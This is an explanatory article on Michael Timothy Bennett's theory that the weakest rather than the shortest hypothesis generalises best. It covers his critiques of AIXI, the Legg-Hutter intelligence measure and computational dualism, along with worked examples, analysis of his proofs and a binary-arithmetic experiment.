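# Michael Timothy Bennett on weakness, simplicity and AI alignment

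## Michael Timothy Bennett and the link between simplicity and intelligence

Michael Timothy Bennett is a computer scientist at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra who works on the theory of learning and intelligence. Many explanations usually fit the same evidence, and much of his work concerns which one a learner, human or machine, should rely on. The usual answer in artificial intelligence is the simplest, meaning the shortest to write down. Bennett argues for the least specific instead. He also rejects several of the field's best-known formal definitions of intelligence, which have the preference for simplicity built in.

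In May 2025 Bennett finished a doctoral thesis at ANU, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), which the examiners accepted without changes. Bennett thanks thirteen advisers from the master's and doctoral years, including Marcus Hutter, whose theory is the main target of Bennett's criticism but who is not on the final supervisory panel. *No Selves, No Consciousness* (2026) still lists Bennett's affiliation as ANU's School of Computing. Many of the papers behind the thesis came out at the annual Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) conferences, where Bennett won the award for best student paper more than once, including in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 award was for "Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness", according to the research lab MINT's notice *Michael Bennett Wins AGI Best Student Paper (Again)*. The 2024 award was for "Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence",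 according to the AGI Society's *AGI-24 Conference Award Winners*.

Bennett's argument about simplicity predates his thesis. An early version appears in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, a preprint from May 2022. The preprint was under review at a journal for three years, so Bennett published its key result at the AGI conferences instead. The central paper is *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), followed by *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) and *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy* (2025). *The Wrong Razor* (June 2026) presents the newest version of the argument.

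### Rival rules for the same data

An intelligence test might show the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and ask for the next one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use this question to show that the data alone don't determine the answer. Almost everybody sees that the k-th number is 2k and answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58.

The longer formula can be rearranged as 2k + 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), where the added product is zero at each of the first four places. Replacing the 2 in front of the product with any other number c gives a formula that still fits the first four numbers, but the fifth becomes 10 + 24c. So for any fifth number, some formula fits the first four and predicts it. Seeing the true fifth number eliminates all but one of these formulas, but adding another factor to the product gives as many new ones.

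A rule generalises if it also holds for cases the learner has not seen. Bennett describes this with sets. A learner sees a set of cases, A, which is part of a larger set, B, and looks for a rule that is enough to reconstruct all of B. (Bennett's later papers call such a rule a policy.) Many rules work for A, so the learner needs a way to guess, before seeing the rest of B, which of them also work for B.

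### From Occam's razor to program length

Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes two uses of the name. The ontological razor favours theories that suppose fewer things exist, while the syntactic razor favours less complex hypotheses. The theories that Bennett attacks use the syntactic razor, which has long been difficult to justify. The obvious defence, that simple theories have done well so far, is circular, because expecting them to keep doing well means extending a past pattern in the simplest way.

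Simplicity has no unit, as Bennett remarks, so theorists measured length instead. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, a learner writes down each candidate rule along with any corrections needed to match the data, and keeps the rule with the shortest total. For the numbers 2, 4, 6, 9, the shortest total could well be "2k, but add one to the fourth" rather than a polynomial through all four points. Bennett uses the version in which the rule must fit the data exactly, so there are no corrections to write down and the learner chooses the shortest rule that fits.

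Length depends on the language, of course. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's way of dealing with this in the 1960s was to count the length of programs for a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program at all. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits, and U is the machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no such short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand compresses by more than ten bits.

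The complexity K of a string depends on the choice of universal machine, but only within limits. For any two universal machines, some program q makes the second imitate the first, so switching from the first to the second adds at most the length of q to the complexity of any string. Legg and Hutter therefore consider K nearly independent of the machine. Bennett disagrees, and much of the case against AIXI depends on this point. A less controversial drawback is that no program can compute K for every string.

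Ray Solomonoff had already built a method of prediction on program length, in two papers of 1964. Take every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, x, and give each one a weight of 2 to the minus its length. To estimate the probability that the next symbol is b, add up the weights of the programs that print b next and divide by the weight of them all:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-l(p)}, \qquad \Pr(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

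The weight 2 to the minus l(p) is the chance of producing the program p by tossing a coin for each of its bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. For illustration, if the rule 2k took 20 bits to write and the polynomial took 50, the rule would start with about a billion times the polynomial's weight. Long programs still stay in the sum. If the next number is 58, the rule 2k drops out and the polynomial gains weight.

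The method has a strong guarantee, which is a major reason the orthodox view has lasted. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process, however complicated, generates the data, the total expected error of the predictions over an infinite sequence stays below a finite bound, which grows with the complexity of the process.

### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

Solomonoff's method only predicts, while AIXI, the idealised agent that Hutter set out in papers from 2001 and a 2005 book, also acts. At each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in. It gives each a starting weight of 2 to the minus its Kolmogorov complexity, then adjusts the weight by how well that environment accounts for everything that has happened so far. It then works through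 the possible sequences of actions and responses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show why looking ahead matters. An agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb. AIXI would climb once its history had made the slide a likely enough explanation of its rewards. No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate K, and even if K were known, searching through possible futures would take far too long. Hutter meant AIXI as an ideal to approximate.

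Legg and Hutter then turned the ideal into a measure. They started from an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent, π, is anything that takes a history of observations, rewards and actions and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. This cap keeps the sums finite and means Legg and Hutter don't have to choose how heavily to discount the future. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment μ, and it represents the "ability to achieve goals". The remaining factor, 2 to the minus K(μ), is the environment's weight and represents Occam's razor. The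 weights have to be unequal because infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to one, and Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler environments more weight.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very high V in chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations has a higher Υ than Deep Blue, because it gets a little reward in almost every environment. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is easy, but it still has a small weight.

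Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so the fact that AIXI has the highest possible Υ is not an independent discovery about it. Any reason to doubt that short descriptions deserve extra weight is a reason to doubt both AIXI and Υ.

### Why compression came to stand for intelligence

A short program that prints a long record is a compressed form of that record. If the shortest programs also make the best predictions, and good predictions are what an agent needs to do well somewhere new, then skill at compression is much the same as intelligence. Better predictions also improve compression, because a predictor that gives a symbol probability p can be used to store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits.

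Human intelligence tests lent the idea some support. In Raven's progressive matrices, the subject picks the shape that continues a pattern, and the right answer follows from the simplest pattern that explains the shapes. Legg and Hutter infer that using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent, but they do not suppose that it always leads to a good outcome. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The questioner hands over the money each time the player says "Yes", but will shoot the player for saying "Yes" to the thirteenth. They argue that "Yes" is still the intelligent answer on the thirteenth round, given what the player knows, even though someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. This is a fair argument about what people mean by intelligence, but a test that rewards simple answers is weak evidence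 that simple answers tend to be true.

By 2023 equating simplicity with intelligence was so familiar that Bennett could write that no one seemed to have challenged compression as a good proxy for intelligence. This claim is too strong if it refers to Occam's razor, whose justification philosophers have long disputed. It is more plausible as a description of the research tradition around AIXI, which treated the shortest hypothesis as the best more or less by definition.

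In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can produce skill at any one task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. But his formal definition again relies on Kolmogorov complexity, and Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, describes it as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's measure that likewise equates simplicity with generality.

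### Enactivism and Bennett's two claims

Hutter, Legg and Chollet all separate an agent from its environment and let the two exchange signals. Enactivism, a view from the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, holds that cognition is something an organism does with its body and its surroundings, which makes it much harder to say where the agent ends. For example, someone adding 478 and 356 with pen and paper first adds eight and six to make fourteen, writes 4, puts a small 1 above the next column, and continues column by column until the page shows 834. The person never has the whole calculation in their head, because the paper stores the carried digits and the columns show what to add next. Many people would lose their place without the paper, even though their brains would be the same. For an enactivist, the process that solves the sum includes the hand and the page. Bennett (2023) adopts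 this view and describes cognition mathematically as a part of the environment.

Bennett's first claim is that weakness predicts generalisation better than simplicity does. A rule is weak if it leaves many possibilities open. "All things are blue crabs" is a short statement that rules out nearly everything, and a long, complicated sentence can assert nothing, so a rule's length need not show how much it excludes. This leads to what Bennett calls Bennett's razor: "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." A rule must still be specific enough to get the known cases right. Bennett accepts that simple models often generalise well in practice. The thesis treats this as a fact that needs explaining, because simplicity is a property of how a rule is written, while generalisation depends on what the rule does.

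The second claim is that nobody can assess intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's behaviour depends on the hardware that runs it, and whether that behaviour succeeds depends on the outside world, including the people who judge the result. Bennett calls the opposite assumption computational dualism, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body were separate and met in the pineal gland. In Bennett's account, AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. Bennett instead describes the software, the body and the surroundings as a single system, and asks how wide a range of tasks that system can complete.

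## Weakness: the definition, the proofs and the experiments

### States, facts and statements

Bennett's theory starts from a set of states, the different ways the world could be, and assumes nothing about what a state contains. A fact is the set of states in which it is true, so "it is raining" is the set of all states with rain. No body or machine can register every fact. Each can express only a finite set of facts, which Bennett calls its vocabulary. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true in the same state.

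Bennett's thesis gives the example of a NAND gate, a basic component of computer chips. The gate has two input wires, a and b, and an output wire, c, which is off only when a and b are both on. In a vocabulary of three facts (a is on, b is on, and c is on), any two can be true together, but all three can't. That makes seven statements: three with one fact, three with two, and the empty statement, which contains no facts.

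The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, itself included. Its weakness is the number of statements in its extension. "a is on" has a weakness of 3, because its extension holds "a is on", "a and b are on" and "a and c are on". "a and b are on" has a weakness of only 1, since nothing more can be added to it. In symbols, with v for the vocabulary, L for the set of all statements and E for an extension:

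$$L_v = \{\, l \subseteq v : \textstyle\bigcap l \neq \varnothing \,\}, \qquad E_x = \{\, y \in L_v : x \subseteq y \,\}, \qquad \text{weakness}(x) = |E_x|$$

Adding a fact to a statement always lowers its weakness, so a statement is weaker than any longer one that contains it. When neither statement contains the other, either the shorter or the longer can be weaker.

### Tasks and correct policies

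A task consists of inputs and correct outputs. An input is a statement, usually an incomplete description of a situation. Its possible outputs are the statements in its extension, which are all the ways to complete the description. In Bennett's chess example, an input is the sequence of moves in an unfinished game, and a correct output is a continuation that ends in a win for White.

A policy is also a statement, and it narrows the choice of outputs. Given an input, the learner may pick only an output that contains both the input and the policy. The policy is correct if, across all the task's inputs, it permits every correct output and no others:

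$$E_I \cap E_\pi = O$$

Here I is the set of inputs, O is the set of correct outputs and π is the policy. One task is a child of another, its parent, if the parent has all the child's correct outputs and all its inputs plus at least one more. The child represents the examples a learner has seen, and the parent is the whole problem. The learner finds the policies that are correct for the child and chooses one. If that policy is also correct for the parent, the learner has generalised.

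This invented example is small enough to work through by hand. The vocabulary has six facts, q, r, s, t, u and w. The five states make these sets of facts true: {q, r, s}, {r, s, u, w}, {r, t}, {s, t} and {r, s, w}. A statement is any set of facts contained in at least one of these sets, so there are 23 statements. The child task has two inputs, {q, r, s} and {t}. Its only correct output is {q, r, s}, and the input {t} has no correct output.

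A correct policy must therefore permit {q, r, s} but rule out {t}, {r, t} and {s, t}. The policies {r} and {s} fail because each permits one of the wrong outputs. Five policies are correct: {q}, {q, r}, {q, s}, {r, s} and {q, r, s}. The shortest is {q}, with a weakness of 4. The weakest is {r, s}. It has a weakness of 5 because {r, s}, {q, r, s}, {r, s, u}, {r, s, w} and {r, s, u, w} all contain it. A learner would therefore choose a different policy by length than by weakness.

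Bennett's 2023 paper has its own example to prove that the two can differ, but it doesn't work as printed. The example's language contains only six long statements, although by the paper's definition every part of a statement is also a statement. If the parts are included, neither of the policies compared, {z} and {j, k}, is correct, because both permit incomplete outputs that are wrong for the task. If the parts are left out, Bennett overlooks the policy {j}, which is correct, as short as {z} and weaker than {j, k}. The conclusion is still right, as the invented example shows.

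### Tasks with no correct policy

Some very simple tasks have no correct policy, because a policy is a single statement. In *A Reply to “Is Complexity an Illusion?”*, Gabriel Simmons (2024) describes a classifier that should answer "red" to a red box and "blue" to a blue one. Simmons represents this with four facts, one for each colour and one for each label. The two correct outputs pair each colour with its own label. A correct policy has to be part of every correct output, but these two share no facts, so the only candidate is the empty statement, which permits everything. Simmons also wrote a program that tried all the other policies, and none was correct.

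Bennett replies that a task with two classes is the parent of two tasks with one class each, and that one can add a fact to the vocabulary to tell the classes apart. Simmons had suggested something close to the first idea, a policy made of several statements instead of one, but this would change the definition. The second idea works if the vocabulary has a fact such as "the label matches the colour", but then the vocabulary already contains most of what the learner was supposed to work out.

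### The proof that weakness is enough

Bennett's first proof is meant to show that the weakest correct policy is the most likely to generalise, assuming that all tasks are equally likely. Every correct policy for the child permits exactly the correct outputs for the child's inputs. So a weaker policy can differ only by permitting more statements that are not possible outputs for those inputs. In the invented example, the child's inputs have four possible outputs, which leaves 19 unseen statements. The policy {q} permits three of these and {r, s} permits four.

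Bennett reasons that any of the unseen statements might be correct in the parent, so there are 2¹⁹ possible sets of new correct outputs. A policy generalises, on this count, if it permits everything in the set. That is true of 2³ sets for {q} and 2⁴ for {r, s}. The general formula is:

$$p(\pi \text{ generalises}) = \frac{2^{\,|\overline{E_I}\, \cap\, E_\pi|}}{2^{\,|\overline{E_I}|}}$$

The bar marks the statements outside the extension of the child's inputs. The formula gives {r, s} a chance of 2⁴/2¹⁹, or 1 in 32,768, which is twice the chance of {q}.

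The formula checks only whether a policy permits the new correct outputs, but the definition of a correct policy also requires it to rule out the wrong ones. Suppose the parent adds the input {w}. This input has eight completions, and the policy {r, s} permits two of them, {r, s, w} and {r, s, u, w}. If only {r, s, u, w} is correct, the formula counts {r, s} as a success, even though it fails the definition by also permitting {r, s, w}.

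Weakness loses its advantage when wrong outputs count against a policy. A policy permits only one set of outputs for any given set of inputs, so it is correct for exactly one task with those inputs. If {w} is added as an input, {r, s} is correct when the new correct outputs are {r, s, w} and {r, s, u, w}, while {q} is correct when there are no new correct outputs. The same is true for every other way of adding inputs. In the example, there are 2,097,150 ways to add them (2²¹, less the two cases in which the parent has no new inputs or has every statement as an input), so each of the five correct policies is correct for that many parents. If all tasks are equally likely, the shortest policy and the weakest are equally likely to generalise.

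Bennett has revised this proof once. The newer version appears in the thesis and in Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, where Bennett credits Nora Belrose with noticing that the original miscounted the tasks. The revised proof treats tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, whatever their inputs, and counts each group of equivalent tasks once.

This does favour {r, s} in the example, but by less than the formula implies. An input comes with all its completions, so the parent's correct outputs can't be just any set of statements. The policy {q} is correct for five different sets of outputs and {r, s} for six, where the formula gives eight and sixteen. Sometimes the weaker policy is correct for fewer sets. Suppose the child's only correct output is {x, y}. The fact x can be true alongside y or any one of six other facts, but no two of these at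 once. The fact y can be true alongside x alone, or alongside any combination of three other facts. Then {x} has a weakness of 8 and is correct for 65 sets of outputs, while {y} has a weakness of 9 and is correct for only 20. The groups also contain different numbers of tasks, so counting each group once means dropping the assumption that all tasks are equally likely.

### The proof that weakness is necessary

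The second proof is meant to show that a learner has to use weakness to get the best chance of generalising. A policy that is correct for the parent must permit all the parent's correct outputs, so its extension must be at least as large as the set of those outputs. The weakest policy's extension is the most likely to be large enough, so Bennett concludes that the learner must choose that policy.

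But a policy can have a large enough extension and still permit the wrong outputs. Suppose the parent in the invented example adds the input {q, r}, and both of its completions, {q, r} and {q, r, s}, are correct. The policy {q} permits both. The policy {r, s} has the larger extension but permits only one. Bennett accepts that another way of choosing can do better for particular pairs of child and parent. To show that weakness does better overall, he relies on averages over all tasks, and so on the count in the first proof.

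### Are all tasks equally likely?

Bennett defends the assumption as the one that adds least, arguing that treating some tasks as more likely than others makes an unnecessary judgement about which goals matter. But "equally likely" means different things in the two versions of the first proof, and the result depends on which meaning one chooses. Giving every task the same chance produces a tie, while giving every set of correct outputs the same chance often favours weaker policies.

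The no-free-lunch theorems also give reason to expect a tie. Under these theorems, if every way of labelling the unseen cases is equally likely, all learners do equally well on them on average. For example, three unseen yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and any set of guesses gets an average of one and a half right. One rule can do better than another on average only if some tasks are more likely than others.

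Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter accept this in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) and give simpler problems more weight. Some learners then do better than others, and a learner can do well on a simple problem with fairly little data. Unequal weights alone do not guarantee a difference between learners, because some unequal distributions are symmetrical in a way that makes all learners perform equally well.

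Whether simple problems deserve the extra weight depends on which problems learners face. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that a preference for simplicity helps only to the extent that it reflects real features of the subject. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) offers some support for this. It studied neural networks, which tend to fit their training data with simple functions, and found this tendency useful on average but not the best choice for every task. It looked for exceptions in four areas, including tables of data and cases where a network learns a misleading shortcut. Learning theory has guarantees for "Occam algorithms", which learn by finding a compact rule for the data, but *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* concludes that these guarantees do not justify Occam's razor.

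Bennett also argues informally for Bennett's razor, the rule that explanations should be no more specific than necessary. The argument is that a less specific statement contradicts fewer possibilities, so it is less likely to turn out false. For example, "it will rain tomorrow" is less likely to be false than "it will rain at noon tomorrow", but it is also less useful to someone planning a picnic. The philosopher Karl Popper gave nearly the opposite advice, to start with the most falsifiable hypothesis, meaning the one that rules out the most. Neither piece of advice can be right for every kind of problem, so it matters how well weak policies do in practice.

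### The binary arithmetic experiment

Bennett tested weakness against length on binary addition and multiplication. Each case was a string of eight bits, with four for the input (two numbers from 0 to 3) and four for the answer, so each operation had 16 cases. Bennett's program deleted the same bit from every string, and the learner had to restore it. The learner saw between 4 and 14 of the complete strings, found both the weakest policy and the shortest policy that fitted them, and used each to reconstruct all 16. A policy counted as generalising only if it produced exactly the right 16 strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

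| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest policy generalised | Shortest policy generalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% | 2 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |

A policy that produced any wrong string failed this test, so the results don't depend on the faulty count in the proof. The strongest result is for addition with 14 examples, where the gap of 44 percentage points far exceeds the margins of error of about 10 points on each rate. The weakest policy still failed almost a third of the time there, with only two cases left to work out.

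Bennett also measured the average share of the 16 correct strings that each policy recovered. This was 74% to 98% for the weakest policy and 48% to 93% for the shortest. This measure is less useful because it ignores any wrong strings a policy produces, and so favours policies that permit more strings.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem, which is about tasks drawn at random from all possible tasks. The experiment used two highly regular tasks, addition and multiplication, in a vocabulary that Bennett chose. The results do show that weakness can beat length on the kind of problem people care about.

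Later papers overstate these results. The 2023 paper reports that the weakest policy generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) calls this a "110 - 500% improvement", but 1.1 times the rate is an improvement of 10%, and five times is 400%. The 1.1 figure compares 11% for the weakest policy with 10% for the shortest, a difference well within the margin of error. The fivefold figure comes from multiplication with six examples, where both policies nearly always failed. If that setting had the full 256 trials, the weakest policy succeeded about 13 times and the shortest about 3.

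Bennett also says in his thesis that weak policies have a greater advantage when there are fewer examples to learn from. In the addition experiments, however, the ratio rose from 1.1 to 2.8 as the examples increased from 6 to 14. In the multiplication experiments, the ratio fell from 5 to 2.2, but the gap between the two policies grew from 4 percentage points to 25.

Bennett returned to the theory in two 2025 papers, *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy* and *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results*. In his thesis, he draws on both but describes what he takes from later work as minor updates to the 2023 argument. The experiments in the thesis chapter on weakness again use binary addition and multiplication.

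### Beyond arithmetic

Bennett's main example of a larger system is the Apperception Engine, a program by Richard Evans and colleagues at DeepMind. It looks for rules that explain a sequence of observations, and the rules it finds often generalise. It considers only universal rules, which apply to everything of a given kind. Bennett argues that this restriction makes the rules weak, and that they generalise so well because of their weakness and a vocabulary suited to such sequences. But Bennett did not measure how weak the rules are, and a universal rule can be very strong. One example is "All things are blue crabs", which Bennett uses to show that a short statement need not be weak.

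The 2023 paper offers only conjectures about neural networks. It suggests that large language models may make things up because their training minimises error without maximising weakness. It also suggests that optimising for weakness might bring about grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training examples. The paper leaves the method for optimising weakness to future research. This would be difficult because the number of statements can double with every fact added to the vocabulary. No other researcher seems to have published a test of weakness in neural networks or repeated the arithmetic experiment.

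## Why Bennett rejects AIXI and software-only definitions of intelligence

### How a bad reference machine can ruin AIXI

Bennett's case against AIXI starts from a result that Hutter helped prove. Kolmogorov complexity depends on which universal machine runs the programs, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI can perform when that machine is poorly chosen.

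Switching machines does little harm to a predictor that uses Solomonoff's method, because it changes the limit on wrong guesses only by a constant. The predictor receives each symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so it keeps getting evidence against a bad starting assumption.

AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get that evidence. Leike and Hutter show this with their "dogmatic prior". For any rule for acting that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. On some universal machine this environment has a very short program, so AIXI gives it a very large weight. As long as AIXI follows the rule, everything it sees fits this environment exactly as well as it fits AIXI's other expectations, so the weight never falls.

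Suppose AIXI gives the threat a hundred times the weight of everything else. Breaking the rule then has an expected value of at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, so AIXI follows the rule whenever the expected reward for following it is more than 1/100 of the maximum. If the task is to predict bits and the rule gets only every third bit right, AIXI still follows the rule and earns a third of the reward, although tossing a coin would earn half. The trap fails only if the agent maximizes its next reward alone.

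The bad machine in this example can run any program written for an ordinary machine if the program gets seven extra bits, which would hardly affect a predictor.

The result also undermines Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Υ, which uses the same weights. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Whichever machine is used, no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of every agent, because for any agent, some environment rewards its behaviour and punishes the alternatives. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

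Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI starts collecting rewards before it has learned much, so its initial assumptions can last forever. One remedy is Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which explores more. Its average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine, but it must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous.

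### Computational dualism

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, treats AIXI's trouble as one case of a wider mistake. Let f₁ be a piece of software, f₂ the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ the world where that behaviour succeeds or fails. Success depends on all three:

$$\text{success} = f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

The same software can do well with one interpreter and badly with another, so Bennett concludes that any claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective.

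The interpreter f₂ corresponds to Descartes's pineal gland. Philosophers have since developed purely physical accounts of the mind, but Bennett thinks AI research has kept Descartes's dualism by treating a program as separate from the machines that run it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation "immortal" because the program can outlive any one machine. Bennett answers that only "mortal" computation exists, because software is just a configuration of hardware.

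Bennett's alternative is pancomputational enactivism (pancomputationalism is the view that everything is a computational system). It rearranges the formula as f₂(f₃(f₁)), where f₂ now stands for the laws of nature, the world runs on those laws, and the mind is part of the world. The formal version uses the same states, vocabularies and tasks as the theory of weakness. For the person adding numbers on paper, the vocabulary could include marks on the page as well as brain states, so the theory doesn't need to define where the mind ends.

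Bennett's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If success depends on hardware, a claim about software is incomplete until someone names the hardware, but it can still be objective. For example, people compare chess programs objectively by running them on the same computer against the same opponents.

Leike and Hutter's result is not about hardware either. The universal machine in their proof sets the weights that AIXI gives to environments before it has seen anything, so it is part of f₁, not the computer that runs AIXI. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior would fail on any computer, even a flawless one.

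In his thesis, Bennett considers the reply that specifying the hardware is enough. He answers that this repeats the mistake, because physics interprets hardware just as hardware interprets software, and nobody knows whether another layer lies beneath physics. But an engineer can state exactly what a processor does with each instruction without knowing the lowest layer of physics. Bennett's own theorems also assume a fixed vocabulary, which amounts to specifying one layer and leaving aside whatever lies below it.

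The charge of dualism is stronger against AIXI. Bennett had already made it in the 2022 preprint, arguing that AIXI thinks in isolation from the environment where it pursues its goals. AIXI's equations place the agent outside its environment, so none of the environments it considers contains the computer that runs it. Naming the hardware doesn't solve this, because the equations have no term for it.

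### Is complexity an illusion?

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett explains in two steps why simple models often generalise well.

Bennett first imagines an unlimited vocabulary that contains every possible fact, meaning every set of states. Any statement then has a one-fact equivalent. For example, the single fact "it is raining and cold" can replace "it is raining" and "it is cold", because it is true in exactly the same states. If every policy can be one fact long, length doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. According to Bennett's proof, the one-fact version also has the same extension as the original, and so the same weakness.

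This last claim is false under Bennett's own definitions, as a small calculation (not Bennett's) shows. In a world with three states, 1, 2 and 3, and a vocabulary of all eight sets of states, the statement {{1,2}, {1,3}} combines "the state is 1 or 2" with "the state is 1 or 3", so it is true only in state 1. The one-fact statement {{1}} is also true only in state 1. Four facts hold in that state: {1}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}. The longer statement already contains two of them, and each of the other two can be added or left out, so its weakness is 2² = 4. The shorter statement contains only one, which leaves three, so its weakness is 2³ = 8.

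In an unlimited vocabulary, adding a fact that a statement already implies halves its weakness. Among statements with the same meaning, the shortest is therefore the weakest. So weakness depends on wording, which is Bennett's objection to length. The shortest statement may also not be correct for the same task, because an output has to contain the policy's facts, not just imply them.

The first step could hold if weakness were defined as the number of states in which a statement is true. Both wordings above would then score 1. Policies that are true in different numbers of states would still differ in weakness, as Bennett wants, even though each could be written as one fact.

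In August 2026, Bennett's *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* renamed weakness "freedom", because people hated the old name, but kept the original definition. Bennett notes in one proof that two statements with the same extension must be the same statement, which contradicts the 2024 step. The paper's main results avoid the wording problem by using a special vocabulary in which every fact rules out one output in one situation. Each set of exclusions then has its own meaning, so no meaning has two wordings, which other vocabularies don't guarantee.

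The second step of the explanation restores the limits on vocabulary. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a finite limit on the information a bounded system can hold. Bennett infers that every body has a finite vocabulary, so not every policy can have a one-fact form. Engineers try to make computer languages versatile, and natural selection favours organisms that adapt. Bennett argues that both processes lead to vocabularies in which weak policies are short.

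Simplicity would then predict success without causing it. Bennett compares this to riding in an ambulance. People who do so are more likely to die, but only because a serious injury makes both the ride and death more likely. Weakness corresponds to the injury, as it would make both simplicity and success more likely.

This explanation is plausible, but Bennett does not measure any real vocabulary to support it. His example has only two facts, a and b, and shows that {a} is shorter and weaker than {a, b}. The same would be true in a vocabulary that nobody had designed or selected, because adding a fact always lowers weakness. The explanation also relies on the 2023 proofs that link weakness to generalisation.

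*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2026) provides more useful evidence by comparing 100 neural networks with the same design and training. On images of handwritten digits, weakness had a correlation of 0.37 with how well the networks generalised, while simplicity did not predict generalisation. On pictures of clothing, the correlation for weakness was 0.38, but simplicity also had some predictive value. This fits the idea that simplicity helps only in some settings. However, a correlation of 0.37 is modest and leaves most of the variation between networks unexplained.

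### Any preference can pass for simplicity

*The Wrong Razor* argues more directly that simplicity means little until someone chooses a code. Suppose a learner has a finite list of hypotheses and gives each one a probability, p(h), however odd. Bennett claims that these probabilities are within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code.

The proof is short. Give each hypothesis a code word of this length:

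$$\ell(h) = \lceil -\log_2 p(h) \rceil, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(h) < 2^{-\ell(h)} \le p(h)$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of bits. This adds less than one bit, so the weight 2 to the minus ℓ(h) is more than half of p(h). The weights add up to no more than 1, so by Kraft's inequality there is a code with these lengths in which no code word is the beginning of another.

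Suppose someone sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and thinks the next number is 58 with 90% probability and 10 with 10% probability. The polynomial that predicts 58 gets the one-bit code word 0, and the rule 2k gets the four-bit code word 1000, so the polynomial is the simpler rule in this code. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/16, each more than half the original probability.

*Against Occam's Razor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that hypotheses far enough down an infinite list must get very little probability, however the list is ordered, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

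A defender of AIXI can accept all this. AIXI's designer chooses one universal machine before any data arrive, rather than a new code for each set of beliefs. Solomonoff's guarantee then holds for every computable process that might generate the data. Whether this justifies Occam's razor is a separate question, and Sterkenburg criticizes the idea that it does in *Solomonoff Induction*.

### BAGI, UNAGI and unseen requirements

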